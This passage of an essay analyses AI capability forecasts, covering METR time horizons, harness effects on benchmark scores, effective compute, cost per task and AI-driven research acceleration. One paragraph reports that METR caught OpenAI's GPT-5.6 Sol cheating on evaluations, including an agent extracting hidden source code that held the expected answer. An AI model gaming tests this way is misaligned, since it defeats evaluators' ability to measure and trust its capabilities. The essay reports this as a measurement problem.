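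Over the same months, Epoch's index would have risen about 6 points at its usual pace, which by Naam's rule is slightly more than one doubling of the 80% time horizon. One likely reason for the contrast is that the benchmarks differ in their range of difficulty. METR's tasks take people anywhere from a second to a day, so an improving agent masters a few more at a time. If most of a benchmark's tasks demand roughly the same skill, an agent that acquires it can solve many of them at once. Every model was close to zero in March, so forecasters had no trend for judging whether the gain was smooth or discontinuous.

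Astra also has a published score of 99.9%. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. The 62.7% comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The 99.9% comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. Both results are for the same model on the same day, so the 37-point gap doesn't come from training or scale. Comparing the 0.5% with the 99.9% would count better software as progress in the model. The 62.7% is the fairer comparison, although the higher score shows what the model can do with good support.

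### Why the record doesn't isolate scale

Jones varied compute and held most other things fixed, as did Zheng and colleagues, but METR's agents differ in nearly everything. Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, developers changed model size, training data and the amount of reinforcement learning. They also trained models to reason at length and use tools, and customers became willing to pay more per task. Companies rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so nobody can redraw METR's chart with compute on the horizontal axis.

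The measured horizon also depends on the software around the model. When METR ran the same models on its old tasks in two different evaluation systems, the horizon of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o but not for Sonnet 4.5, so Sonnet's rise may be due to chance.

In a 2025 post, Greenblatt wrote that he had found the arguments for very rapid progress that year reasonably compelling, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting training runs much larger than GPT-4's. If those arguments had been right, agents might have reached an eight-hour horizon by August. The companies did scale up, but GPT-5 reached only about 2.3 hours on the tasks METR used at the time. Progress was faster than before, but it did not jump as a forecast based on scale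 had suggested.

More recent evidence from Anthropic also suggests that scale alone doesn't explain the progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but with great uncertainty.

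There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the data from public models alone would fit a single step up at Mythos, and that sustained acceleration appears only when internal models are included.

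iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

A trend over time can still be useful for prediction as long as money, compute, researchers and new methods keep growing together roughly as they have. But a developer can't use it to predict what would happen if compute grew tenfold and everything else stayed the same.

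### What a tenfold increase in effective compute buys

Effective compute is an attempt to measure gains from better methods and more hardware on one scale. If a new algorithm lets a developer match an old model's performance with a tenth of the training compute, effective compute has grown tenfold even though the hardware hasn't changed.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the effect of each tenfold increase in effective compute on AI systems that already match top human professionals. He suggests that developers could run three times as many copies at once, and that each copy would be 1.25 times as fast and more capable. By one measure, each copy's rank in a profession would improve by a factor of 20, as if the 2,000th-best software engineer became the 100th-best. By the measure he prefers, each copy would improve by about 1.2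 standard deviations.

The two measures differ most at the top, where each additional standard deviation brings a larger proportional improvement in rank. In a profession of two million people, moving from the median to one standard deviation above it improves a person's rank from one millionth to about 300,000th, a factor of about three. Moving from three standard deviations above the median to four improves it from about 2,700th to 63rd, a factor of more than 40.

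Greenblatt's main evidence is a few comparisons between models. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on several human exams, including 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.0 on a graduate test of quantitative reasoning, and he thinks it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Performance in competitive programming and mathematics also improved by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. Rougher comparisons, using human brain size or DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, gave him estimates of two or more standard deviations.

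Greenblatt calls the post speculative, and the evidence is thin for a forecast that goes beyond the best humans, because the exams have clear right answers and the estimates of effective compute are guesses. Effective compute also can't be used to show that scale caused an improvement, since it counts every better method as more scale. It is most useful for converting between growth in compute and growth in time horizon. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute has recently grown about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. If the time horizon doubles every four months, each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about two and a half doublings, or a horizon roughly six times as long.

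### Are longer horizons just more expensive?

Ord argues that reasoning models owe much of their improvement to longer, more expensive answers, and the argument applies to agents too. METR limits how many tokens an agent may use, but checks that the limit was high enough. A time horizon therefore measures what an agent can do with a generous token budget, and METR's chart does not show how much longer tasks cost to complete.

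Suppose a new agent has twice the horizon of the old one but costs ten times as much per task. The doubling would not mean that the agent had become a cheaper substitute for human work. But Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, the new agent's abilities would cost as little as the old agent's within 12 to 17 months. Letting a model reason at length can also improve later models, because a developer can keep the answers that pass a check and train the next model to reach them more directly.

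The dispute is hard to settle with public figures such as OpenAI's. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. As spending on agents rose, the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours went from 23% in March to 46% in October. But the researchers were also giving agents far more work, so higher spending per researcher doesn't show that each success cost more.

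Ord's side is right that the horizon measurements don't hold cost fixed. It is still unclear how much of the growth came from spending, because new models also bring new pretraining and reward training. An experiment could separate these effects by giving several generations of models the same budget per task and measuring their horizons again. Until someone does this across METR's suite, forecasts from the trend are best read as predictions of what agents will be able to do at some price.

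### The longest tasks

METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours. When an agent approaches that limit, the data don't constrain the far end of its fitted curve, and better results can lower its estimated horizon. METR took the real results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

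A few tasks can also change the result. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a small group of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these problems, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of problem.

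By June, cheating had become another obstacle to measuring task horizons. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

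*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, responds to the shortage of hard tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Agents did worse when a task called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

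### Time horizons in everyday research

Naam thinks the gap between METR's tasks and real work is larger than most forecasts allow. From company data, he estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

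OpenAI's success rates give a more mixed picture. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Applying METR's formula to these figures and those for two-to-four-hour tasks, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives a rough idea of the change:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

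At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but at 80% it hardly grew. The calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of those points, but it suggests how Naam and the optimists could both be reading the data correctly. Agents got much better at occasionally completing long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. On METR's suite, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

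Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Researchers also hand over harder work as agents improve, which could hold the success rate down, so slow growth in OpenAI's figures may understate progress.
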